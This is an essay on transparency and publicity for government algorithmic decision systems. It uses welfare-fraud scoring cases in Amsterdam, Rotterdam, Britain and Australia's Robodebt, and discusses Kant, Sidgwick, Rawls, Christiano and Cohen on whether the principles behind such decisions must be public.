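# Transparency requirements for algorithmic decision systems, and how they differ from publicity

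## Algorithmic decision systems and what can be seen of them

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes, or substantially shapes, a decision about a person, together with the rules and staff around it. Governments use such systems to select benefit claims for investigation and to inform decisions about who stays in jail before trial. Companies use them to judge who is creditworthy and what to charge for insurance. Some systems use rules that would fit on a page, while others combine hundreds of facts about each person in ways that the officials who act on the result could not explain.

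Critics of algorithmic decision systems usually demand transparency, which means that information about a system or institution is available to people outside it. Political philosophers have an older demand, publicity, which requires that people subject to an exercise of power be able to know and judge the principles and reasons behind it. People often treat the two as the same, but whether they are depends a good deal on what can be seen in a decision system and who is looking at it.

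### From past cases to a decision

Some of the best-documented examples are systems for detecting welfare fraud, because journalists have gained access to several of them. One is Smart Check, which Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications and tested on real applicants in 2023. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, traces how the city built and used it.

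The city started with past investigations, each labelled according to whether the case had been worth investigating. A computer program searched those cases for patterns that distinguished the two labels. The result was a trained model, in effect a formula that staff can apply to people outside those cases. Smart Check's model used 15 facts about an application to produce a risk score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on for further investigation.

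A system's inputs are the facts it receives about a person. Its workings are the model, the model's weights and the cut-off, which together turn the inputs into the output. The cut-off is easy to overlook, but somebody has to choose it, and a lower one sends more people to the investigators, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Lighthouse Reports suspected that Amsterdam had set its cut-off too low in the pilot.

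Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms that its agencies use, describes what employees did after an application was scored. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee of a different department made the final decision. A flag did not automatically lead to refusal, but it could still harm applicants, since investigators could demand bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes.

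A model trained on old cases can only be as good as those cases. More than half of the cases in Amsterdam's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas city staff working without the model had flagged around 7 per cent of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that its labels left room for subjective judgement. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model could reproduce that bias.

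Rotterdam used a larger system to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, an analysis of the model by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, found that it used 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance. The model was based on 12,707 past investigations, according to a report carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each a branching series of up to nine questions about a person, such as "Is your gender female?", that ended in a number. Each new tree corrected for the errors of the ones before it. The sum of these numbers, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, was the person's risk score. Between 2017 and 2021, officials ranked every welfare recipient in the city by that score and drew their investigations from the top tenth, which came to about 1,000 people in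 an average year.

Some systems apply rules that people wrote instead of learning from past cases. Since April 2025, The Hague has used software that deducts wages from welfare payments by fixed rules. It passes the file to a clerk if data are missing, the case does not fit the rules or the amount exceeds €150. The city describes the software in the Algorithm Register entry *Automatic verification of income on Social Security benefit*. Anyone with the rules and the claimant's figures can work out the result on paper, and can ask the people who wrote a rule what it is for. Nobody wrote the rule in a learned model, so there may be nobody who can explain its purpose.

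Systems also differ in how much they leave to the official who makes the final decision. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers who take reports about children at risk see a score that estimates, among other things, how likely a child is to be placed in care outside the home. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of that system, describes how the worker weighs the score together with the family's records and the call itself before deciding whether to open an investigation. But when the score for placement outside the home reaches 18, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to open one. The software then shapes the decision without making it, because choosing not to investigate becomes harder than investigating.

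### What an office can show or hide

"Open the algorithm" is too imprecise a request, because an office can disclose at least five separate things: whether it uses a system at all, what the system is for, the system's inputs, its workings, and its record of results. An office can disclose some of these in detail without disclosing the rest.

It can be hard to find out even whether a government department uses an algorithmic system. In October 2026 a British MP, Ben Spencer, asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the country's benefits, how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023. He also asked what share of the referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. In the reply, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said it did not use such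 models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". But according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department has confirmed that it is testing a machine-learning model to help choose which claims its staff should review under Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age.

Both statements can be true. A review of whether a payment is correct differs from a fraud investigation, and the word "directly" does not rule out a model that only helps staff choose whom to check. Still, a claimant who had read only the parliamentary answer could easily conclude that no model had any part in that choice.

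Most offices are willing to state a system's purpose, which is the disclosure that reveals the least. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find good grounds for refusal in a larger share of those it investigated. What a model predicts may differ from the system's purpose. Rotterdam wanted to find fraud among all its welfare recipients, but the labels used to train its model came only from people the city had already investigated.

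Agencies can disclose a system's inputs in more or less detail. Amsterdam used the register to name the kinds of facts that Smart Check considered (home address, housing situation, earlier benefits, assets and income), but did not list all 15 inputs. The DWP withholds more. It told IBTimes UK that some of the criteria in its trial must stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check contains neither the weights nor the cut-off, though the city assured readers there that the algorithm made clear which data had led to a label. The city had chosen a type of model designed for people to be able to follow, and it handed over code and documentation at once when Lighthouse Reports filed a public records request. The term "opacity" is used both for this kind of missing information and for cases where an office could publish a model in full and people would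 still understand little of it.

A record of results shows how often the system's flags turn out to be right and who bears the mistakes. Even a complete record can need interpreting. Amsterdam's first model seemed biased against non-Dutch applicants by one measure, but the Dutch fared worse by another. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, it flagged 43.88 per cent of those without Dutch nationality and 25.86 per cent of the Dutch. Among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.60 per cent of the Dutch and 33.33 per cent of the others. Someone has to decide which of these errors matters more before using the figures to judge whether the model was biased.

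A published record can also become outdated. Amsterdam adjusted its Smart Check model to remove bias, then tested it on incoming applications. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, Dutch applicants fared worse than foreign ones, and the model was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city dropped it. The register entry marks Smart Check as out of use, but the September 2025 version, published almost two years after the city abandoned the pilot, still describes the model as fairer than the old process on almost every sensitive characteristic and better than staff at assessing applications.

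A duty to disclose does little when an agency has not tested its system for bias, because there are no results to publish. Rotterdam's programmers had written a script to test whether the model singled out people by gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed to Braun and colleagues that it had not used the script. Rotterdam did say that it suspended the model after similar internal checks found bias. CNAF, the French social security agency, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own model for bias.

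Partial figures also need careful reading. The DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that another of its models, which screens requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, had identified around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years that an agent then reviewed and rejected. That figure excludes flagged requests that agents let through. Without knowing how many there were, nobody can tell how often the model was wrong or how often agents simply went along with it.

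### Who is looking

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) adopts the view that explaining something means giving an audience the information it needs to reach a justified understanding of it. The information needed depends on what the audience wants to do and what it can follow, so an explanation that satisfies an expert may be useless to a layperson. Explanations of decision systems have four distinct audiences: the person affected, the official, the auditor or court, and the public.

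The person affected, about whom the office makes the decision, wants to know whether it got her facts right, why it treated her as it did and whether she has grounds to object. In Rotterdam she could not easily find out. Few of the people under investigation realised that a system had scored them, and those with a score did not know how the city calculated it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

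An official who sees a score on the screen has to decide when to trust it and when to overrule it. Familiarity with the system's typical mistakes may help more with this than access to its code. Amsterdam wrote work instructions and trained its staff for Smart Check, partly to keep them from relying too heavily on the model's output.

Auditors and courts need the deepest access. An audit is an examination of a system by someone other than those who built or run it, with stated access and a stated standard. The journalists' work in the two Dutch cities illustrates how much access an audit can require. Braun and colleagues spent nearly two years collecting their material. Rotterdam gave them the source code, the list of inputs and eventually the model file, which let them change one fact about a person, such as gender, and see how the score changed. The city refused to share the training data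 on privacy grounds, then released them by accident in the code of a web page of charts. In Amsterdam, where data protection law also limited access, the city ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and sent back totals. This protected the applicants, but the journalists had to trust the body they were examining, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The public has no legitimate reason to see any individual's case file. It needs to judge whether an office should be using such a system for this purpose and with these results, and it relies mostly on registers, parliamentary answers and the press to do so. An auditor needs the model file with its 500 decision trees, but a Rotterdam mother facing a home visit would find nothing in it that she could use.

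### A claimant and three inputs

An invented case, much simpler than the real ones, illustrates the difficulty. A benefits office uses a decision system to screen 10,000 claims a year and investigates those that the system flags. The office tells claimants about the screening and names the system's three inputs: the number of forms they have returned late, the number of months they have lived at their current address, and the size of their household. These inputs are plausible, since Rotterdam's model used the number of days people had lived at their address.

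One claimant has returned five forms late, has lived at her address for 12 months and is in a household of two. The system flags her, and an investigator writes to ask for her bank statements.

She can check every input. If the office had recorded a form as late when it arrived on time, she could produce the receipt and insist on a correction. But all three numbers are right, and she still does not know why the system flagged her. She cannot tell which of the numbers counted, how much they counted, or whether one of them was in her favour. She also does not know what the office would say if she asked why facts like these justify sending an investigator to her home. It is unclear whether she lacks information, reasons, or both.

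## Kant's test of whether a principle could be made public

A claimant who asks why her late forms justify an investigation wants to know the principle on which the office acts. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that anyone could test such a principle by imagining what would happen if the person acting on it announced it to everyone. He described this test in 1795, in the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, an essay on how states might end war. He wrote that actions that affect other people's rights "are unjust if their maxim is not consistent with publicness". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, as distinct from the act itself. Other translators use "publicity" instead of "publicness".

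Kant reached the formula by setting aside everything in public law that depends on circumstances, such as how people happen to behave, until only its public form remained. He argued that nobody can claim a right on grounds that others could never know, because justice has to be open to everyone's knowledge. A maxim fails the test if the person acting on it has to keep it secret because announcing it would defeat his purpose and turn everyone against him. Kant thought that opposition so general could arise only because the maxim threatened everyone with injustice.

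### What the test covers

The test applies only to the maxim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), neither the act nor the person's actual motives have to be fit for disclosure. A tax inspector who keeps a taxpayer's file confidential may still be willing to publish the principle she acts on, that inspectors investigate returns whose figures do not add up. *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations* (Novak, 2025) reports a broader version by David Luban, a philosopher of law, who asks whether someone could still get away with an action if people knew both the action and the reason for it. Luban's version covers secret acts that Kant's does not.

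Kant's test is also hypothetical, so an official can carry it out alone without publishing anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luban thought that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity was to make it more likely that they would be made public. That is an argument for actual disclosure, which Kant's formula does not require.

The official has to imagine an ideal audience, which, on the reading Novak takes from the Kant scholar Kevin Davis, consists of rational people who put their own interests aside and consider the general interest. Real audiences may cheer an unjust measure against an unpopular minority or resist a fair tax. If the test depended on what they accepted, whether a maxim was just could change from one town to the next.

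Kant warned that passing the test does not show that a maxim is just, since someone powerful enough has no need to hide his plans. A dictator, for example, can announce that he will jail his critics and then do it.

Kant closed the appendix with an affirmative formula, which holds that maxims that need publicity to achieve their end agree with both right and politics. For example, a benefits office that waives penalties for claimants who report their own mistakes needs claimants to know about the policy for it to work. Kant put off explaining the formula and never returned to it, so scholars have had to guess what he meant. Novak reports Allen Wood's view that a policy of this kind already fits ends that everyone shares, and needs disclosure to win people's support. García-Marzá doubts that the two formulas are compatible, because the affirmative one depends on how a real public responds.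 The affirmative formula also seems too permissive, since a ruler who wants to frighten his subjects into silence must publicize his threats too.

People who cite Kant on openness often draw on a different idea, from his essay *What Is Enlightenment?*, published eleven years earlier. In it he defended everyone's freedom to make "public use" of their reason, by which he meant writing as a scholar for the reading public. He called the reasoning people do in an official post "private", the reverse of how most people would use the words today. An army officer on duty must obey orders, citizens must pay their taxes, and a pastor must preach his church's doctrine, but they may all argue in print that the army is badly run, the taxes are unjust or the doctrine is mistaken. On this division, a benefits investigator would have to apply the office's rule at work but could publish criticism of it outside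 work.

Public use of reason is a freedom for critics, whereas the formulas in *Perpetual Peace* limit the principles on which people may act. But the freedom is less useful when critics cannot find out what those principles are.

### A large state and a small one

Kant considers a small state that divides the territory of a larger one, which needs continuous land to survive. He asks whether the larger state may take over the smaller. If the larger state announced that it absorbs neighbours whose land it needs, small states would unite against it early, or other powers would fight over the small state. Either way, the announcement would ruin the plan, and Kant takes this as a sign that the maxim is wrong.

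But the result depends on how strong the other states are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if nobody was likely to intervene, the large state could announce its maxim and still act on it, so the maxim would pass the test.

Kant's treatment of rebellion has the same weakness. He argued that people founding a state could not openly reserve a right to rebel, because a ruler they could lawfully overthrow would not be a ruler. But the ruler can announce that he will execute the leaders of any revolt, since his power is irresistible and the announcement does him no harm. It seems to follow that a stronger despot has more maxims that pass the test.

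An ideal public would presumably condemn the conquest however weak the neighbours were. Kant's general statement therefore seems to rest on what rational judges would accept, while his examples rest on whether a plan could still work once people reacted to it. He never explained how the two tests fit together. This matters for a benefits office, because it is far more powerful than any claimant and could announce many unfair rules without having to give them up.

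### Raids, dates and self-defeat

Whether a maxim passes the test can depend on how much detail it includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of police who plan to raid the local mafia on a particular day. If they announced the date, the mafiosi would hide and the raid would achieve nothing. A maxim that includes the date therefore fails, though hardly anyone would call the raid unjust. The police could safely announce the more general maxim that they keep the timing of raids secret.

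Stating a maxim more generally can also rescue maxims that deserve to fail. Suppose that the courts' real aim is peace, but judges let people believe it is justice because people accept decisions more readily when they think them just. Announcing this would end the deception. The judges could, however, announce the more general maxim that officials may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another where that best serves the real goal. Kant did not say how general a maxim should be. The test rules out harmless secrets, such as where an army stores its weapons in peacetime, if maxims are very specific, and it lets almost anything through if they are very general.

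It is also unclear why a plan's failure under publicity should indicate that the plan is unjust. Kant offered no proof and compared his principle to an axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luban answers that self-defeat is a sign of injustice only if the reaction that would defeat the plan rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Small states are entitled to defend their independence by uniting against a conqueror, but mafiosi who leave town before a raid to evade arrest have no such justification. With Luban's condition, we can explain why keeping the date of the raid secret is innocent without first finding the right level of generality.

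This answer makes the test harder to use. Kant had promised a criterion that was easy to apply, but on Luban's reading officials need a prior view about who is entitled to resist them. Officials would have to ask who would object or change their behaviour if they knew the rule, and whether those people would be within their rights. Arguments about secret scoring rules are usually about these questions, so the added difficulty seems justified.

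### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, rejected the idea that a right action must always be able to bear publicity. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by how much happiness they produce overall, and some actions do good only while few people perform them. In *Methods of Ethics*, he compared celibacy with lying. Universal celibacy would be a disaster, but society can openly permit celibacy because the desire to marry does not weaken when people know they don't have to. Open permission to lie, however, would wear away the moral feeling that keeps most people honest.

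A utilitarian who is sure that a particular lie would do good may have reason to tell it but never defend it in public. Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to "do and privately recommend" what it would be wrong to advocate openly. He also thought the view that secrecy can make an action right should itself be kept fairly secret.

The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They argue that anyone who judges actions by their consequences must accept that it is sometimes right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly.

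Sidgwick limited the doctrine severely. He thought that it could apply only rarely, that concealment tends to damage a person's own habit of honesty, and that a group that relaxes a moral rule among its members usually does so for their convenience and not for the good of the community. An office that cited him to defend a secret rule would have to answer these objections.

Cholbi (2021) shows in *What's wrong with esoteric morality* that many objections to secret morality fail to move a utilitarian. The objection that a secret morality is no morality at all settles the matter by definition. The utilitarian can answer the objection that secret morality involves deception by saying that deception is sometimes right. Holding people to standards they do not know about seems unfair, but a utilitarian need not blame anyone for failing to meet them.

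Cholbi's own objection concerns evidence. Every moral theory places burdens on people, and those who bear a burden know how heavy it is in a way that others cannot fully learn secondhand. They can still be wrong about it, as Dickens's Scrooge is when he thinks ordinary moral demands are excessive. But nobody can justify the burdens without consulting the people who bear them, so Cholbi concludes that nobody can justify a theory while hiding it from those people.

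A utilitarian official might answer that she can ask claimants how distressing a home visit is without telling them the rule that triggers it. This would give her only part of the evidence, because claimants could hardly say whether they can accept the visits without knowing what the visits are for.

In *Publicity in morality* (2010), the philosopher Brad Hooker defends the requirement, now associated mostly with the American philosopher John Rawls, that moral rules be fit for people to acknowledge and teach openly. In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016), he replies to Sidgwick's defenders by pointing out that they agree that good public rules should guide everyday decisions and that nobody deserves blame for following the best ones. Since people ordinarily blame others for doing wrong, Hooker argues, the same rules should determine what is wrong. Otherwise someone could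 do wrong by following the best public rules, and someone else could do right in secret and still deserve public anger if the secret came out.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that the public should sometimes condemn a person who acted rightly. Hooker thinks this is too far from what people mean by blame, but his argument will not persuade someone who is willing to revise the ordinary notion of blame. Cholbi's argument is probably stronger, because the utilitarian has to accept only a claim about what outsiders can know.

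### A scoring rule that claimants could adapt to

The invented benefits office scores claims on late forms, months at the current address and household size. Suppose it refuses to publish the weights and the cut-off because claimants would adapt to them, or "game" the system. Britain's DWP gave a similar reason for withholding some of the criteria in its trial.

The worry is reasonable, though stronger for some inputs than for others. If a recent move raised the score, a dishonest claimant could give an old address. If late forms raised it, claimants might start returning them on time, as the office had asked, but lateness would then no longer help the office pick out the claims worth checking.

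Stated narrowly, the maxim is to investigate everyone whose three inputs add up to more than a particular cut-off. If the office announced the full formula, so many claimants might adapt that the rule would stop working, and the maxim therefore fails Kant's test as he worded it.

On Luban's reading, the test depends on who would defeat the rule and why. A fraudster has no justifiable ground for giving a false address, so his evasion does not count against the office. But publication might also bring protests from women whom the office had flagged mainly for a recent move, which they had made to escape violent partners. They would have good grounds to object, and an office that kept the rule secret to avoid hearing them would fail the test. Such an office can always claim, however, that it is only worried about fraudsters.

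An ideal public might well accept a more general maxim that an office may withhold the details of a selection rule when publishing them would help people evade a legitimate check. The "Glomar response" in American law, in which an authority refuses to say whether a document exists, is a close parallel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a general rule permitting such refusals can pass Kant's test as long as the public can debate the grounds for refusing and procedural checks are in place. Unlike Sidgwick, a government with such a rule openly admits that it sometimes keeps its grounds secret.

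Applied to a scoring rule, those conditions ask a lot of the office:

- It has to tell people that it uses a system, what the system is for and which parts it is withholding.
- The acceptable grounds for withholding have to come out of open debate, for instance in a legislature. Gaming might be one of them, and a supplier's trade secrets would need a separate defence.
- Someone independent has to see the complete rule and check whether publishing it really would help people cheat, and whether honest claimants would have good reason to object to it.
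- Claimants need a way to contest an investigation and its outcome before a person who can look beyond the score.

The independent check matters most because members of the public can judge the general maxim but can't judge the narrow one without access to the rule. Without this check, an office could hide an unlawful rule behind the general maxim as easily as a sensible one. The office should also keep secret only what the argument for secrecy covers. The risk of gaming is no reason to withhold the system's error rate, for example, because nobody could use it to cheat.

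### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, introduced in 2015, the government demanded repayment from people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits. It identified them by comparing their reported incomes with tax office data, a process called income averaging, according to The New Daily (2023). The tax figures covered a whole year, but benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, so the government spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights. A woman might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. Her truthful reports of having no income would then appear false, and she would seem to owe money.

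The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily reports. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020. The government also reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

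A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It found that the Robodebt scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. The legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes its description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". Witnesses said officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was lawful. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the commissioner remarked on how little interest anyone seemed to have taken in the scheme's legality, and on how far public servants had gone to oblige ministers who wanted savings. She also found it "truly dismaying" to learn of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide its lack of a legal basis.

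Any government could announce that it recovers money from people who were not entitled to it. The commissioner's account suggests that at least some officials acted on a narrower maxim, which was to raise debts by averaging despite the lack of a legal basis, and to keep that quiet. Had they announced it, people would have refused to pay and the courts would have supported them. This resistance would have been based on the law, so the maxim fails on Luban's reading as well as on Kant's. The officials also could not have justified their secrecy by citing the risk of gaming, because learning that a debt is unlawful doesn't help anyone cheat the benefits system.

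The averaging was not secret. A tribunal that hears appeals against government agencies had already struck it down in numerous decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme stayed in place until 2019. The Prime Minister of Australia said that victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts had raised concerns "over and over again". His government had promised the inquiry at an election and had a strong reason to stress its predecessors' failings, but the tribunal decisions support his claim.

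Anyone with the tax figure and a calculator could have reproduced one of these debts, so publishing the formula would have added little. The people who received the notices needed to know what officials had been told about the law. An official could have applied Kant's test privately in 2015 and seen that the maxim failed, but she would have had no obligation to tell anyone.

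## Publicity in Rawls and in later liberal theory

An official can apply Kant's test privately and never tell anyone the result. The American philosopher John Rawls instead made publicity a lasting condition on institutions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he called a society well-ordered if everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others accept them, and if the main institutions generally satisfy those principles and people generally know that they do. A benefits system that treated everyone justly would still fall short of this standard if nobody could recognise it as just.

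Rawls used a thought experiment only to find the principles of justice. He imagined people choosing them behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life, so that nobody could tailor the principles to suit himself. That agreement is hypothetical, but citizens of a well-ordered society actually know the principles and know that others accept them. He thought they needed this knowledge because people who cooperate also compete over how to share what they produce. A shared conception of justice gives them a standpoint for settling their claims, and without one they are tempted by distrust and resentment to act in ways they would otherwise avoid. He admitted that existing societies are rarely well-ordered, since people dispute what is just.

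One version of publicity, the "full publicity condition", extends to the philosophy itself. According to Brian Kogelmann's chapter *Putting the Philosopher in the Model* (2021), everyone in Rawls's just society must in some sense have access to *A Theory of Justice* and related works. Scholars disagree about what this requires, and Kogelmann thinks that insisting on it has significant benefits and drawbacks. Most of the debate covered here concerns two narrower ideas, public rules and public reason.

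### Public rules

The idea of public rules concerns what principles of justice require of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions a principle must meet to serve as a public standard.

- Its success must not depend on anyone's ignorance, either of the principle or of the fact that others know it.
- It must be definite enough to give clear directions, and people must be able to obtain the facts they need to apply it.
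- Others must be able to check, to a sufficient degree, whether people comply with it.

The first condition requires everyone to know the rules, to know that the others know them, and to know that the others know this too. For example, two people are not playing chess if each moves the pieces correctly but has no idea that the other is following rules. Sidgwick's secret morality does not meet this condition, because it works only while most people are unaware of it.

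The second condition excludes principles that depend on facts citizens have no means of getting, including some principles that sound attractive. A government might aim to make everyone's welfare equal, but nobody can measure welfare accurately, so citizens could not tell what the principle required in a given case. Rawls gave this as one reason for judging a society by how it distributes "primary goods", such as rights and income, which people can observe.

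The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because on the most plausible reading people need only be able to check overall compliance. For example, anyone can see from the state of a park whether visitors mostly take their litter home, without knowing what any particular visitor did.

### Public reason

Rawls's idea of public reason is that people should justify political power only with reasons that all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse. He thought that in any free society, even intelligent people reasoning in good faith would always disagree about religion and about what makes a life good. A Christian may therefore follow her faith in her own decisions about abortion, but to argue for a legal ban, she has to offer reasons that people of other faiths or none could share.

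A rule can meet the three conditions on public rules and still lack a public reason. Suppose a city paid lower benefits to unmarried couples and published the exact amounts. Everyone could know the rule, apply it and check the payments. If the only argument for the rule was a religious doctrine about marriage, it would still fail the test of public reason. Conversely, the rule "help those in need" has a justification that almost anyone could accept, but it is too vague for anyone to check.

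It is unclear which government decisions public reason covers. *Freedom and Equality* (Baccarini 2015) explains the idea using Rawls's principle of legitimacy, which concerns power exercised under a constitution whose essentials citizens can endorse. Some philosophers accordingly apply public reason only to constitutional essentials, and others to any matter of public concern. On the narrow reading, public reason might not apply to a benefits office's choice of scoring factors. Those who have used public reason to criticise machine learning, such as Reuben Binns, need a reading closer to the broad one.

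Two objections apply on either reading. The first is that the limit encourages insincerity. The Christian who is not allowed to give her real reason has an incentive to offer another that she does not find convincing, and the debate gets worse. The second is that people disagree about political values as well as religious ones. If disagreement disqualifies religious reasons, it is hard to see why it does not also disqualify equality of opportunity, and then hardly any law could be justified. Defenders of public reason have to explain why disagreements about justice are different. The problem also arises in ordinary administration. Almost everyone agrees that a benefits office should detect fraud, but reasonable people disagree about how many innocent claimants it may investigate for each fraudster it finds.

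### Autonomy, friendship and stability

Rawls's writings contain three arguments for public reason, which his defenders also use to defend public rules. The first concerns political autonomy. People are politically autonomous if they understand the constraints they live under and freely endorse the justification for them. They cannot endorse a justification that rests on someone else's religion, or constraints they cannot identify. Rawls hoped that in a just society people could regard their obligations as self-imposed, even though nobody chooses the society they are born into.

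Philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Steven Wall doubt that people have a strong interest in this kind of autonomy. Public reason requires citizens to set aside some arguments that may be sound, so the interest has to be strong enough to justify that loss. The objection seems weaker against public rules, since people can learn what a rule requires without anyone setting aside a good argument. But the conditions on public rules still exclude principles that might be fairer if someone could apply them.

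The second argument is about civic friendship, the good that citizens enjoy when they maintain just institutions together. Rawls compared it to the pleasure that members of an orchestra take in a good performance. They need to play the same piece, which is the role of public reason, and to hear one another, which is the role of public rules. Critics reply that democracies without public reason may achieve civic friendship just as well, and that it may not be important enough to justify restricting what people can argue. The comparison fits claimants and taxpayers, who both have reason to want to see that others are contributing fairly, though it probably does not match how a claimant under investigation feels.

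In the stability argument, publicity is only a means to stability. If people are more likely to support institutions they think are just, then institutions that can show they are just will last longer. This psychological claim could be false, since people might support some institutions more if they knew less about them. Stability is also worth having only when the institution is just. Taken alone, the argument gives an office a reason to appear just, which may be easier than being just. The autonomy argument avoids this problem, because people who endorse a false account of the rules are not endorsing the rules they live under.

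### Being able to see that one is treated as an equal

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a different version of publicity. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) argues that a society must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see. He calls this public equality. He starts from the principle that a just society advances everyone's interests equally, and adds that the people who have to apply this principle disagree about what justice requires, lead different lives, have fallible moral judgement, and are biased in how they interpret other people's interests.

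A well-meaning ruler who sincerely assures a woman that he has given her interests equal weight could easily have misunderstood what matters to her, and his mistakes are likely to favour people like himself. Since she knows this, his assurance gives her little reason to believe that she is being treated as an equal. She needs to be able to see for herself that she is. Cholbi similarly objects to secret morality because outsiders cannot fully know how heavy a burden is for the person who bears it.

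People disagree about whether each law treats them equally, so Christiano looks for equality in the framework within which they settle their disagreements. He thinks this equality requires democratic decision-making, liberal rights such as freedom of conscience and expression, and a minimum of economic resources. A voter who loses can see that her vote counted as much as anyone else's. If a legislature barred a single innocent citizen from voting in one or two elections, Christiano thinks this clear violation would justify overturning the decision.

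For Christiano, a principle is public if someone with normal faculties who makes a reasonable effort can see that institutions carry it out. Public equality does not require every part of an institution to be open. A court may hear cases in private when the defendants are children, for example, because secrecy can sometimes serve people's interests equally. Christiano also holds that much of law and policy rests on principles that are "not fully public", since legislators have to act on controversial views of justice. They may do so if they stay within the framework.

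This makes Christiano more permissive than Rawls about the reasons citizens may offer one another. Zelić (2015), in *Public Equality, Public Reason and Liberal Community*, notes that Christiano places no restriction on their content, and argues that the limits of public reason would realise public equality more deeply. For Christiano, a legislature may adopt a harsh benefits policy on grounds that half the country rejects. But he sees agencies mainly as a means of carrying out the legislature's decisions and protecting public equality. An agency can hardly rely on the fairness of the vote if nobody can tell whether its rules do what people voted for.

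### Cohen's housework and Williams's rules

All these theories assume that justice should be visible, but the philosopher G. A. Cohen denied that it has to be. His dispute with Rawls's defenders began with pay. Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, and in particular the least advantaged. A surgeon might refuse to work in a poor district unless she is paid three times the normal salary, and the poor might then be better off if she gets it. Cohen thought that a just society also needs an egalitarian ethos, a shared attitude that would lead the surgeon to consider the worst off when choosing her work. He allowed her some room to pursue her own interests, and made an exception for especially burdensome work.

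Andrew Williams replied in 1998 that nobody could tell whether the surgeon was complying. We would have to know which of the jobs open to her would most help the worst off, how much self-interest she was allowed and how burdensome she found each job, and even she might not know these things. Williams concluded that we should reject principles that are "too epistemically demanding to be public and stable", and apply justice to things that people can observe.

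In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), Cohen responded with the example of a couple who share the housework. Most egalitarians think it unjust for a woman to do more of it than her husband for no good reason. Suppose the husband says he can't wash up because his back aches. To find out whether he is doing his share, his wife would have to know how bad the pain is and compare all the other work each of them has done. A principle of fair housework might therefore fail the conditions on public rules, but it would be odd to conclude that justice doesn't apply to housework. Paula Casal, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sums up Cohen's answer as "good-faith efforts, not omniscience".

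Cohen's other example was Britain during the Second World War, when everyone was expected to "do his bit". Cohen thought justice required this, even though nobody could have specified how much sacrifice it involved. In many cases other people could not tell whether someone was doing enough, and some people could not tell whether they were doing enough themselves.

Defenders of public rules can accept both examples by limiting their claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they might say that vague duties are acceptable when the burden on each person is small compared with the good the effort achieves. Washing up is a small burden for the husband, and winning the war was a great good. As the burden grows relative to the benefit, a definite rule becomes more important. Without one, someone might take a gruelling job without realising that justice allowed her to refuse it.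 People who make large sacrifices also have reason to want assurance that others are not exploiting them. Lister's *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019) develops this last point into the claim that some duties of justice bind people only if others do their part. The defenders' reply does not settle cases in which the burdens and benefits are about equal.

Casal (2021), in *Gender, Social Justice and Publicity*, suggests that the two sides are closer than they appear, because the egalitarian ethos can be restated as more precise rules that would satisfy Williams. She thinks this only partly vindicates Cohen, since Rawls's followers could adopt the same rules. Cohen still seems right about the housework, because a husband who invents a backache to avoid it is treating his wife unfairly even if no one can ever prove it.

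### Good faith in a public office

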